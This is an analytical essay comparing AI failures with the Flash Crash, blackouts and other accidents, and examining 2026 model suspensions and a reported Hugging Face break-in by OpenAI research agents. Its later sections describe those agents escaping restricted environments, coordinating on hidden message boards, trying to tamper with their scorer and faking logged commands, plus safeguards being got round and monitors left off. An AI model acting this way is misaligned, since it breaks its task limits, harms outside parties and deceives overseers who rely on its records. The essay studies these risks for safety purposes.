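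CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds. A blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds, so nobody could have pressed a button in time. Instead, a computer paused the market under rules people had set in advance. The price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after the pause.

The pause likely helped, given its timing, but we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without it. Low prices might have attracted buyers anyway, and CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard. Still, the pause seems to have worked in a way that the trading firms' separate withdrawals did not, because it stopped everyone briefly and let them resume at the same time. The firms' withdrawals were more like the protective relays in the 2003 blackout. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar safeguards across all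 share and share-derivative markets.

In June 2010, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across the country. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but the Flash Crash had not been large enough to trigger them.

A circuit breaker protects only against the danger it measures. Most of the 154 stocks Knight traded moved by less than 10 per cent, so a halt based on price could not have prevented much of its loss. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a separate rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, but Knight had not complied with it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

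Markets can pause because a short halt does little harm. Companies keep operating while their shares aren't trading, and an exchange can stop all its customers at once and cancel bad trades afterwards. A power grid has none of these advantages. Power stations have to match demand at every moment, and stopping the flow of electricity is itself a blackout. Operators can cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, as FirstEnergy failed to do in 2003, but even that causes a smaller blackout.

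Some AI systems would be as hard to pause as a power grid. A city that relied on AI to send out ambulances could not safely pause the system unless human dispatchers were ready to take over.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, has warned of a military version of the Flash Crash. He told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up, and asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which interactions escalate too quickly for people to control. He gave the example of share trading, where nobody can intervene within milliseconds. In Foreign Policy (2018), he notes that battlefields have no fail-safe like regulators' power to take a stock offline.

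An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armies. Each might lose less if both paused, but an army that paused alone could be overrun, so neither will stop first unless it can trust or verify that the other will stop too. An exchange can also cancel a trade after it is made, which is impossible with a missile strike.

War has some delays that electronic markets lack. Drones have to travel, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. A border clash between machines becomes a war only if more forces join in, and people may still have to order that. Cyberattacks have fewer physical delays, and the human delay shrinks if governments let machines decide when to send reinforcements. Scharre thinks large, networked swarms of drones are likely over the next several decades.

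According to a summary of the interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and "circuit breakers" vital. An army could adopt some of these without an enemy's agreement, such as limits on how far its drones may pursue a target or how many may fire without a new order. The army would lose some speed, so the pressure Scharre describes would also push it to loosen those limits.

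### When human involvement becomes negligible

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out a much broader argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). It has four steps:

1. AI may cause very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
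3. Events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.
4. If people are not involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

They compare this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car covers before the driver reacts. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brakes, and better brakes would not shorten that distance.

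Grace and her co-authors note that the argument could rest on several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, companies may develop new AI systems faster than earlier technologies, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, or society may change faster in response. The Flash Crash is evidence only about fast action, so it doesn't help us judge whether a government would have time to regulate a new weapon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom they quote, worries about the time between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable AI, because researchers and governments need that time to act on what they have learned.

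People can keep some control over fast events by setting limits in advance, so speed alone need not mean losing control. Software stopped trading in the E-Mini without anyone stepping in, but it followed a rule that people had chosen. They did not need to predict that a mutual fund would sell 75,000 contracts, because the software checked for dangerous price moves whatever their cause. Such limits fail if the danger does not affect anything people thought to measure, or if the system can get around them.

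The fourth step also needs separate support, since people could leave fast decisions to machines that reliably do what people want. Whether people could build such machines is a question about alignment, not speed.

The AI Impacts page lists several counterarguments. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. The argument would also apply to many other technologies, so it may be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. And anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity needs strong evidence.

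The most important reply is that AI will also speed up the detection of problems and the response to them. Suppose that a fault doubles in size every 10 minutes, and people take 30 minutes to notice it and another 30 to decide what to do and do it. In that hour, the fault grows 64-fold. If AI makes both the fault and the whole response ten times faster, the fault still grows 64-fold. But if AI speeds up only the noticing, the response takes 33 minutes while the fault doubles every minute. The fault could then grow more than 8 billion-fold, so in practice it would spread to everything it could reach.

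The reply therefore works only if AI shortens every slow step. Knight's staff needed a rule for when to disconnect the system and help finding the cause more than they needed faster detection. Warnings arrived before trading began, and staff could see the unwanted positions growing once the market opened. Slow diagnosis also delayed Microsoft's repair of Exchange Online. AI could speed up diagnosis, but a company that still waits for a manager's approval would still have that delay.

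### Putting AI on call

Software companies usually keep someone on call to deal with failures at any hour, but some engineers want to give this job to AI. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argues that AI agents should wake a person only when they meet something new. A fast agent with permission to act would remove most of the human delay.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the ones they cannot fix. A system that controls another has to be complex enough to handle every state the other can get into, so a general-purpose incident-response agent is itself very complex. When it meets a problem it can't solve, it may try several repairs and make matters worse before a person gets involved. That person has to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact,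 perhaps while the agent is still making changes. Hochstein cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that agents pursue their goals in ways people would never expect.

This is Perrow's objection to safety devices, applied to AI responders. Hochstein is making a prediction and doesn't measure how often AI responders fail. People can also make an incident worse, as Knight's staff did, so the useful comparison is between the harm caused by AI responders and the harm caused by human ones.

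Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and its staff fix each in an hour. AI agents would fix 95 of them in five minutes each but make the other five worse. Total downtime is lower with the agents unless those five last more than about 18 hours each. But if harm grows with the square of an incident's length, total harm is greater with the agents once the five last more than about four and a half hours each. So a company could have lower average downtime and a greater chance of disaster. Its staff would also get less practice, because they would see only the incidents the agents failed to fix.

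The risk depends on what the agents are allowed to do. If an agent can only disconnect a faulty server or stop a rollout, it can do few unexpected things, and people can usually reverse its actions. Allowing it to rewrite code and change permissions lets it solve more problems but makes the system harder to understand afterward. The five-second pause in Chicago was a simple response to a complicated event, and it did not require the exchange's computers to diagnose anything.

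### Is society adopting AI too slowly for this to matter?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Even when everyone gets access to a product overnight, people and organisations need time to change how they work.

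Their strongest evidence comes from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the infection.

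Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between whether people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. When dangerous new uses appear, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to respond, as they did with circuit breakers after the Flash Crash.

That example is less reassuring than they suggest. Automated trading had spread through a major market before the new circuit breakers arrived, and regulators could learn from the crash because the market survived it. Two years after the crash, Knight still lacked adequate controls.

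The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can use a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites studies in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week. The group is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

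These percentages show that AI reaches cautious professions quickly, but they are little evidence of tight coupling. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still has time to reject the answer. Working hours are also a poor measure of danger, which depends more on what a system can change before anyone checks it than on how many people use it or for how long. The mutual fund's program ran for 20 minutes on the day of the Flash Crash, which would hardly have registered in a survey of time spent using software.

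Both sides' figures date from 2025 or earlier, before the agent failures of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in supports the AI Futures Project on one point, because a single developer's tests harmed another company without the research model involved being more widely adopted. Amazon tightened its controls after the Kiro outage, which shows that adoption can slow as well as grow. Hochstein reports that even Tane doubts most teams will put AI agents on call.

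A few aggressive adopters can cause a fast accident, but a worldwide loss of essential services would require hospitals, utilities and food distributors to depend on AI too. Slow adoption in those sectors gives them time to install automatic limits and practice working without AI, though they may not use that time. Knight Capital still hadn't connected its $2 million limit more than a year after the SEC's rule took effect.

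## Could an AI-driven failure be undone?

If nobody stops a failure in time, the lasting damage depends on whether people can undo it. A failure is fully reversible only under four conditions:

1. People can restore the old state, because the earlier version still exists and they know how to run it.
2. They can manage without the system in the meantime.
3. Someone has both the power and the will to withdraw it.
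4. The harm it has already done is not itself permanent.

The earlier cases met these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Could people restore the old state? | Could they manage meanwhile? | Did someone have the power and will to act? | What harm remained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No, the reactor never ran again | Yes, it was one power station among many | Yes, but decay heat continued after shutdown | A ruined reactor, no detectable effect on health |
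| Corn blight, 1970 | Yes, within about two years | Yes, most of the crop survived | Yes, the seed companies | A lost part of one harvest |
| Blackout, 2003 | Yes, within days in most places | With difficulty | FirstEnergy had the power but did not see the need | Billions of dollars in costs |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Yes, mostly within half an hour | Yes | Yes, the exchanges | Little, since the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
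| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, almost entirely within ten days | With difficulty | Yes, CrowdStrike | Lost time and money |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, in about a day | Yes | Yes, OpenAI | Whatever users had done on its advice |
| Exchange Online, 2026 | Yes, in about a day | With difficulty | Yes, Microsoft | Cancelled operations and lost money |

Restoring a failed system matters less when something else can replace it, as other sources replaced the power from Three Mile Island. But even a complete repair is not enough if the harm is permanent. Repairing the plant at Bhopal could not have brought back the thousands of people who died.

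In all these cases, the failure also hurt the organisation that could end it. CrowdStrike's customers were furious, and seed companies could not go on selling corn that died of blight. Nobody had to overrule an owner who was still making money from the faulty system. These recoveries are therefore weak evidence that a harmful system would be fixed if it remained profitable.

### Models that can and cannot be withdrawn

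A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. It cannot do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run and copy the model. When OpenAI postponed the release of an open model in July 2025 for more safety checks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not be able to take the model back once it was released.

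If 100,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99.9 per cent of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and each owner can make more. The developer can then do little except help protect whatever the model might damage.

Even a hosted model is hard to withdraw if people can no longer do its work. Shelby's example was a bank that scraps its old rules for monitoring payments once an AI model has taken over. Lost skills can take longer to replace than the old software, which engineers might reinstall in a day. Suppose a country needs 900 people to run its food distribution by hand, but only 100 still know how. If each trained person can train two newcomers every two years, the country has 300 trained people after two years and 900 after four.

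### The suspensions and pauses of 2026

In 2026, the US government and two AI companies stopped or delayed work on advanced models several times:

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | A government order, after researchers got round the model's safeguards | 12 June to 1 July | Access worldwide, with a stricter filter |
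| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that a new model was very good at hacking | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some training, though the largest planned run was still on hold at the announcement |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October | Training and internal use, without internet access |
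| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | From November until at least January | Nothing by early December, though smaller research projects never stopped |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

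The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including another developer's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved it on 26 June.

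The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it was an easy test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few customers can have come to depend on it in that time. Anthropic's other models also stayed available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for five years would be much harder.

Pauses in training are weaker evidence, because they take nothing away from customers. They can prevent future harm but cannot undo what has already happened, such as the unauthorised activity linked to OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about that activity by October.

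The pauses did give engineers time to find weaknesses. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these weaknesses before training resumed, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

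The companies were also willing to accept some expense and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security requirements were very expensive and delayed research. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

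Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

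These decisions show a willingness to slow down, but the companies mostly chose when to stop and restart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him as adding that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a promise nobody has yet tested.

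### When those doing the work oppose a rollback

In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano argues that people could eventually lose the power to withdraw AI even if they wanted to. He gives two reasons. First, nobody else could do the work as efficiently, so each company or country would find it hard to opt out alone. Second, people may not discover the problem until the AI systems are powerful enough to stop them from fixing it.

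Christiano imagines a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. The AI systems do almost all the important work and run most of the armies that matter. If people order a rollback, mostly AI systems would have to carry it out, and the order fails if they oppose it. Christiano expects gradual drift more than open conflict. He compares humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions but never sees results and cannot find out whom to hold responsible.

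The argument is strongest when it concerns dependence, which doesn't require AI to be hostile. People can also oppose a rollback, for instance if their income or medical care relies on the system. In a democracy, a government that wanted to withdraw such a system might lose the next election.

The AI systems themselves would oppose a rollback only if they wanted something other than what people want. If they reliably obeyed, they would help to carry it out, though it could still be slow and expensive. Christiano, who does not treat misalignment as certain, estimates that it reduces humanity's potential by 10 or 20 per cent in expectation, and by close to 100 per cent if alignment fails as badly as possible.

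### Losses that come slowly

People might also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions can prosper while paying less attention to what people want.

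Workers today can make demands because they can strike. A general strike stops most of the economy when people do 90 per cent of a country's work, but if they do only 5 per cent, the government can wait for them to give up. People could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to shape politics and culture, and political decisions can then favour further automation.

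In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Bales's polycrisis is similar.

Suppose a society can withstand a shock of 100 units and loses 2 per cent of its remaining strength every year. It could survive a shock of 50 units after 34 years but not after 35. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss the gradual decline, which was most of the cause.

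Tight coupling describes these processes poorly, because a society that changes over decades has plenty of slack. Officials might have years to consider each step and be able to reverse it at the time. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the whole process still becomes irreversible, because the people who would want to reverse it lose their influence. No component has to fail, and each company may be doing what its owners want. Perrow's idea of interactive complexity fits better, since changes in the economy, politics and culture affect one another in ways that are hard to follow. Tight coupling may still describe the last stage of Kasirzadeh's scenario, when a shock hits a weakened society.

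The main objection to both accounts is that slow change gives people many chances to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that a long chain of events separates a new AI ability from its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people use the technology, so companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points. This is a good reply as long as institutions still respond to people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions would gradually stop responding, which would make the number of chances matter less.

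If each person had an AI system that reliably did what they wanted, it could also help them defend their interests by warning them that they were losing influence and helping them organise. But the most powerful systems might belong to a few companies or governments, whose interests could differ from everyone else's. People can also have political influence without working, as pensioners do now. That is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work.

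Both accounts are hard to test. Almost any social problem connected with AI could count as an early sign, and so could prosperity if it depended on machines people did not control. Better evidence would be a measurable loss of influence, such as governments becoming less responsive to voters as they came to rely less on taxes from wages.

### Resilience or restriction?

If some AI systems cannot be withdrawn, governments can try to stop dangerous ones from spreading or prepare society to withstand them. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for preparation. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI justify extraordinary government action.

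They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that are expected but not yet seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The order against Fable 5 did all three to some degree. Christopher Padilla, a former US trade official, criticised the government's approach to AI after it lifted the order, and CyberScoop quotes him on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

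Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Controls on nuclear weapons were costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would therefore have to restrict open models and perhaps research too. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make those restrictions ineffective.

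Suppose one barrier stops 95 per cent of attacks. Five independent defences that each stop only half would together stop about 97 per cent. If one of the five failed completely, the other four would still stop about 94 per cent, but if the single barrier failed, every attack would get through. The advantage shrinks if the defences share a weakness.

Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's best example. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download many of them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and improved how they installed patches. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids. They also propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking access to dangerous ones,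 which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker had used AI.

The Fable 5 case gives some support to their view. If Anthropic's tests are right, suspending one model did not deprive attackers of the reported ability, because they could have used other models. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expects it to make the model harder to use for defence.

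Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and government action might have reduced the harm. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to work together, which the US government often does badly.

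The case that an AI-driven failure could be undone is weaker where recovery comes too late. If an engineered disease kills millions of people before doctors have a vaccine, those deaths are permanent even if society recovers. A system failure that harms no one directly can also do so indirectly if repairs take too long. If a country has food for 20 days and needs 60 to restore distribution, its people face 40 days without enough to eat. Larger stocks or trained staff could close that gap, but only if they were in place before the failure.

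Restricting access to a dangerous model for even a few months can therefore be valuable if defenders use the time to make repairs. Suppose a developer announces a model that can break into hospital computer systems, and 1,000 hospitals start repairing theirs that day, finishing at an even rate over six months. If attackers get the model immediately, all 1,000 hospitals are vulnerable. If restriction keeps it from them for three months, 500 hospitals will have finished their repairs by the time they get it. But if the hospitals put off the repairs until then, all 1,000 will still be vulnerable.

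## Does the analogy survive if the failing system pursues goals?

An AI agent that cannot finish its task one way may try another, unlike the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, which did not look for other weak points in the plant. Engineers often judge a set of barriers by how rarely they would all fail at once by chance, and that figure can be badly misleading when something is trying to get through.

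### A million attempts

If three independent barriers each fail 1 per cent of the time, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If ordinary events test the barriers once a day, the average wait for a triple failure is more than 2,700 years.

Suppose a process makes n independent attempts to get through, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for a million attempts. A thousand agents each making one attempt a minute would reach a million in less than 17 hours.

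Real attempts are neither independent nor random, and this can make the danger greater or smaller. It is greater if the process learns. An agent that can tell when it has passed a barrier, and can continue from there, can pass the three barriers one at a time instead of needing them all to fail at once. This takes an average of 100 attempts at each barrier, or 300 in total.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 preserved their progress by posting their findings on their message board. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others began working on the attack. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own code on the company's servers.

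The danger is smaller if the attempts are all alike. Suppose one system in 100 has a flaw that gives each attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the other 99 have no flaw that the agents could find. The average chance per attempt is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is only about 1 per cent. Copies of one model may well repeat one another's failures like this.

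Repeated attempts also attract attention. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm that ends the process, the agents will get through before the alarm goes off only about 1 per cent of the time. But this holds only if the alarm is switched on. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account of the incident, monitors reading the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running during the tests.

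The 63 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast. A few hundred attempts that build on one another can be more dangerous than a million that repeat the same idea.

### The Morris worm

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the Hugging Face break-in with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to find out how large the network was, so he designed the worm to copy itself from one computer to the next. He released it on 2 November. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed the machines it reached, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, but realised he had already lost control.

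System administrators at universities and research centres, most of them strangers, exchanged warnings and cut network connections. Teams at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the program apart overnight. At a meeting five days later, government and technical experts concluded that somebody needed to be in charge of such emergencies. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of response teams took about 15 more years, largely because teams in different countries first had to learn to trust one another.

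Both incidents began as experiments, and nobody intended the damage. Silicon Prairies argues that society should even welcome such incidents, because institutions learn from them. CERT is a good example, but Sagan's work on nuclear weapons shows that organisations often fail to learn from near misses.

However, the worm is a poor model for the agents' behaviour. It could use only the methods Morris had written into it, so administrators who understood the program knew everything it could do. The agents at OpenAI worked out new methods as they went along.

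### Accident or purpose?

The argument for calling the break-in an accident is that many ordinary decisions had to combine to cause it. Patel explains in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) that OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a problem seemed impossible. That choice has an innocent explanation, and so do the impossible tasks, the shared service and the missing monitors.

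Even so, the break-in was probably not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because he reserved that term for cases in which everyone had tried very hard to be safe. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent strange files to its servers as early as 13 May. Researchers found no sign that this early probing led to a breach. But OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted a faster response, so if the break-in was an accident, it was an avoidable one.

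Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses the agents' purpose instead. In NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026), he points out that nobody told the models to cheat and says they "didn't care". He expects a bad outcome if companies keep making AI more capable without knowing how to make it care about instructions. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American disagrees, saying the system did what it was asked and has "not gone rogue".

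The test's instructions are evidence against the sceptic's view. They told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

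#### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the test's automatic scorer, not to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, and they explored three ways to get around that check: replacing the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, falsifying the record of their actions, and tampering with the scorer itself. They hoped Hugging Face held material showing how the scorer worked.

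This aim was narrow, but the agents pursued it together, and some put their own tasks at risk. Some disabled the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If the experiment didn't work, they would almost certainly fail their own tasks. Others left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had stopped running. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident a "major warning shot".

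Soares told NPR that people were lucky the models didn't seem able to cover their tracks. But a month later the investigators reported that in about 7 per cent of the records, agents had faked at least one action, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes they found were small tests, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and not people, although a person who relied on the same record could be fooled too.

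#### What would settle the question?

Four kinds of evidence would help to choose between the two readings:

| Question | Favours accident | Favours purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when engineers remove the impossible tasks and the shared service? | The behaviour stops | Agents find other reasons and other channels |
| What do agents do when people shut them out? | They stop or wait | They look for a way back in |
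| Whom do they try to deceive? | Only the scorer | People as well |
| Where did the behaviour come from? | One training run or setting | A tendency across many models and tasks |

The evidence is mixed. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of them waited for it to return. After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board, agents built new ones, which looks like resistance, but they seem to have done so because many copies shared a tendency to look for help, not because a plan survived the wipe. These agents had only just started running, and the one that founded the main board did not know about another board already in use for five hours. A shared tendency is less sinister than a plan but harder to remove, because deleting messages leaves it in place.

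Other evidence suggests that the behaviour went beyond one test. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, where the agents had pretended to be an administrator. Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal networks. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that attack, which fell outside the period OpenAI had asked them to study.

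The investigators also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants independent researchers to study both questions after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until someone does, we can conclude only that the agents acted purposefully and knowingly broke the rules, and that the investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to harm people.

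The two readings are compatible, since a series of ordinary mistakes can create an opening that a purposeful system then uses. They imply different fixes, though. Better isolation and monitoring may be enough if the opening was the main problem, but if the main problem was the agents' persistence, OpenAI also has to change how it trains its models.

### Would different safeguards fail together?

Developers also use alignment techniques, which are meant to give models the right goals in the first place. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026) whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time are far better than one that fails 1 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, because all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases. But if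 the ten always fail together, the chance of failure is 10 per cent, and the single technique is better.

They examine seven techniques:

- training a model on people's ratings of its answers
- training it on another AI system's ratings
- having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model
- having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge
- finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty
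- having a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker systems, then training a model on the results
- building a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals

For each technique, Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that might defeat it:

| Condition | Techniques that fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or lower performance | 2 | 1 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
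| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalise from their training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

The first three techniques on the list are inexpensive and fit easily into current methods, but they all fail under the same five conditions, so a developer who uses all three may get little more protection than from one. Debate and changing a model's internal patterns complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both clearly fail, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. The system without goals has the fewest weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable, so companies have a strong incentive to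 build something else.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. It is also not wholly consistent, because they list splitting up tasks as safe against feigned good behaviour and collusion in their table but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They leave out monitoring, though they consider it a promising extra layer because it works so differently from the other layers.

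Two of the conditions, feigned good behaviour and collusion, make layered defences weaker against AI than against ordinary faults. Cold weather disabled both O-rings on Challenger, a common cause that involved no intent. An AI system that feigned good behaviour would itself be the common cause of failure, and it would have the most reason to feign good behaviour when people were deciding whether to trust it.

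The Hugging Face investigation had a mild version of this problem. The AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading, and one failed to make clear that another agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

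### People pursue goals too

Accident theory has never required a system's parts to be passive. The organisations in Sagan's study of nuclear weapons had their own aims. Leveson's approach, which treats safety as a problem of control, covers managers and operators as well as machines. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly attributes the break-in to a whole system of tools, permissions, network paths and monitoring, not just to a model.

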